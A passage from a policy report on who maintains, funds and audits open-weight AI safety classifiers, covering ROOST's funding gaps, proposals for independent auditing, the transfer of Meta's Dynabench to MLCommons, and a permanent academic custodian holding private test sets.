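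| Sustainability | Funding from enough sources that no single funder's exit can end the work | Partly. ROOST has several funders but still lacked full-time development engineers in May 2026 |

ROOST can't close some of these gaps. It can't publish training data that belongs to OpenAI, and it can't fix a guard's legitimacy after a developer has trained it. NVIDIA's documentation for the defensive Aegis adapter has an entry for whether groups that the model could harm took part in its design and testing, and NVIDIA answered "None of the Above". NVIDIA deserves credit for disclosing this, since most developers don't address the question.

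Accountability is the gap ROOST could most easily close. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outside auditing has become practical because newer methods need fewer queries, so the remaining obstacle is organisational. Open weights make auditing even more practical, because auditors can run as many tests as they like. ROOST could pay an independent team to test the guards in its model community each year and publish the results and each developer's response.

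### Handing a tool over

A company that loses interest in a tool can give it to another organization. Meta built Dynabench, a platform where people write test questions that AI models get wrong, and in 2022 it transferred the platform to MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues present this as the step that Google's Jigsaw never took with Perspective. MLCommons is a non-profit association whose working group on AI risk includes members from industry, universities and civil society. It also maintains AILuminate, a public safety benchmark with numbered versions.

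The precedent has limits. MLCommons is legally a business association, so companies whose products it tests can also be members. This structure protects it if one company leaves, but makes it less independent of the industry as a whole. Dynabench was also easier to take over than a classifier would be. A guard needs new tests and sometimes new training as language changes, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that grants usually end long before that work does. They have found no lasting way to fund it and have not estimated its cost.

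One proposal is for three academic associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. The group would oversee model versions, maintain labelling rules and archive benchmarks, and it could take over tools that companies retire. The proposal also suggests that Jigsaw pay for part of the transition.

Open guards have an advantage here because anyone can take over a model released under Apache 2.0 without the developer's permission. If Mistral stopped maintaining Shieldstral, a university could publish a corrected version. But because Mistral hasn't published its training data, the university could only train the existing model further, as the clinic's contractor did, with the same risk of damaging something it hadn't tested.

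A permanent custodian could reduce that risk by keeping a shared set of test messages for each serious harm, including clinician-checked messages from people at risk of suicide. Contractors could then test a retrained guard on these messages before releasing it. Privacy makes this difficult, and Hartmann and colleagues name it as one of the two main constraints on their whole proposal. Real messages of this kind come from patients and helpline callers, who shared them in confidence. The custodian might have to keep the messages private and test the guards itself, which it can do because the weights are open.
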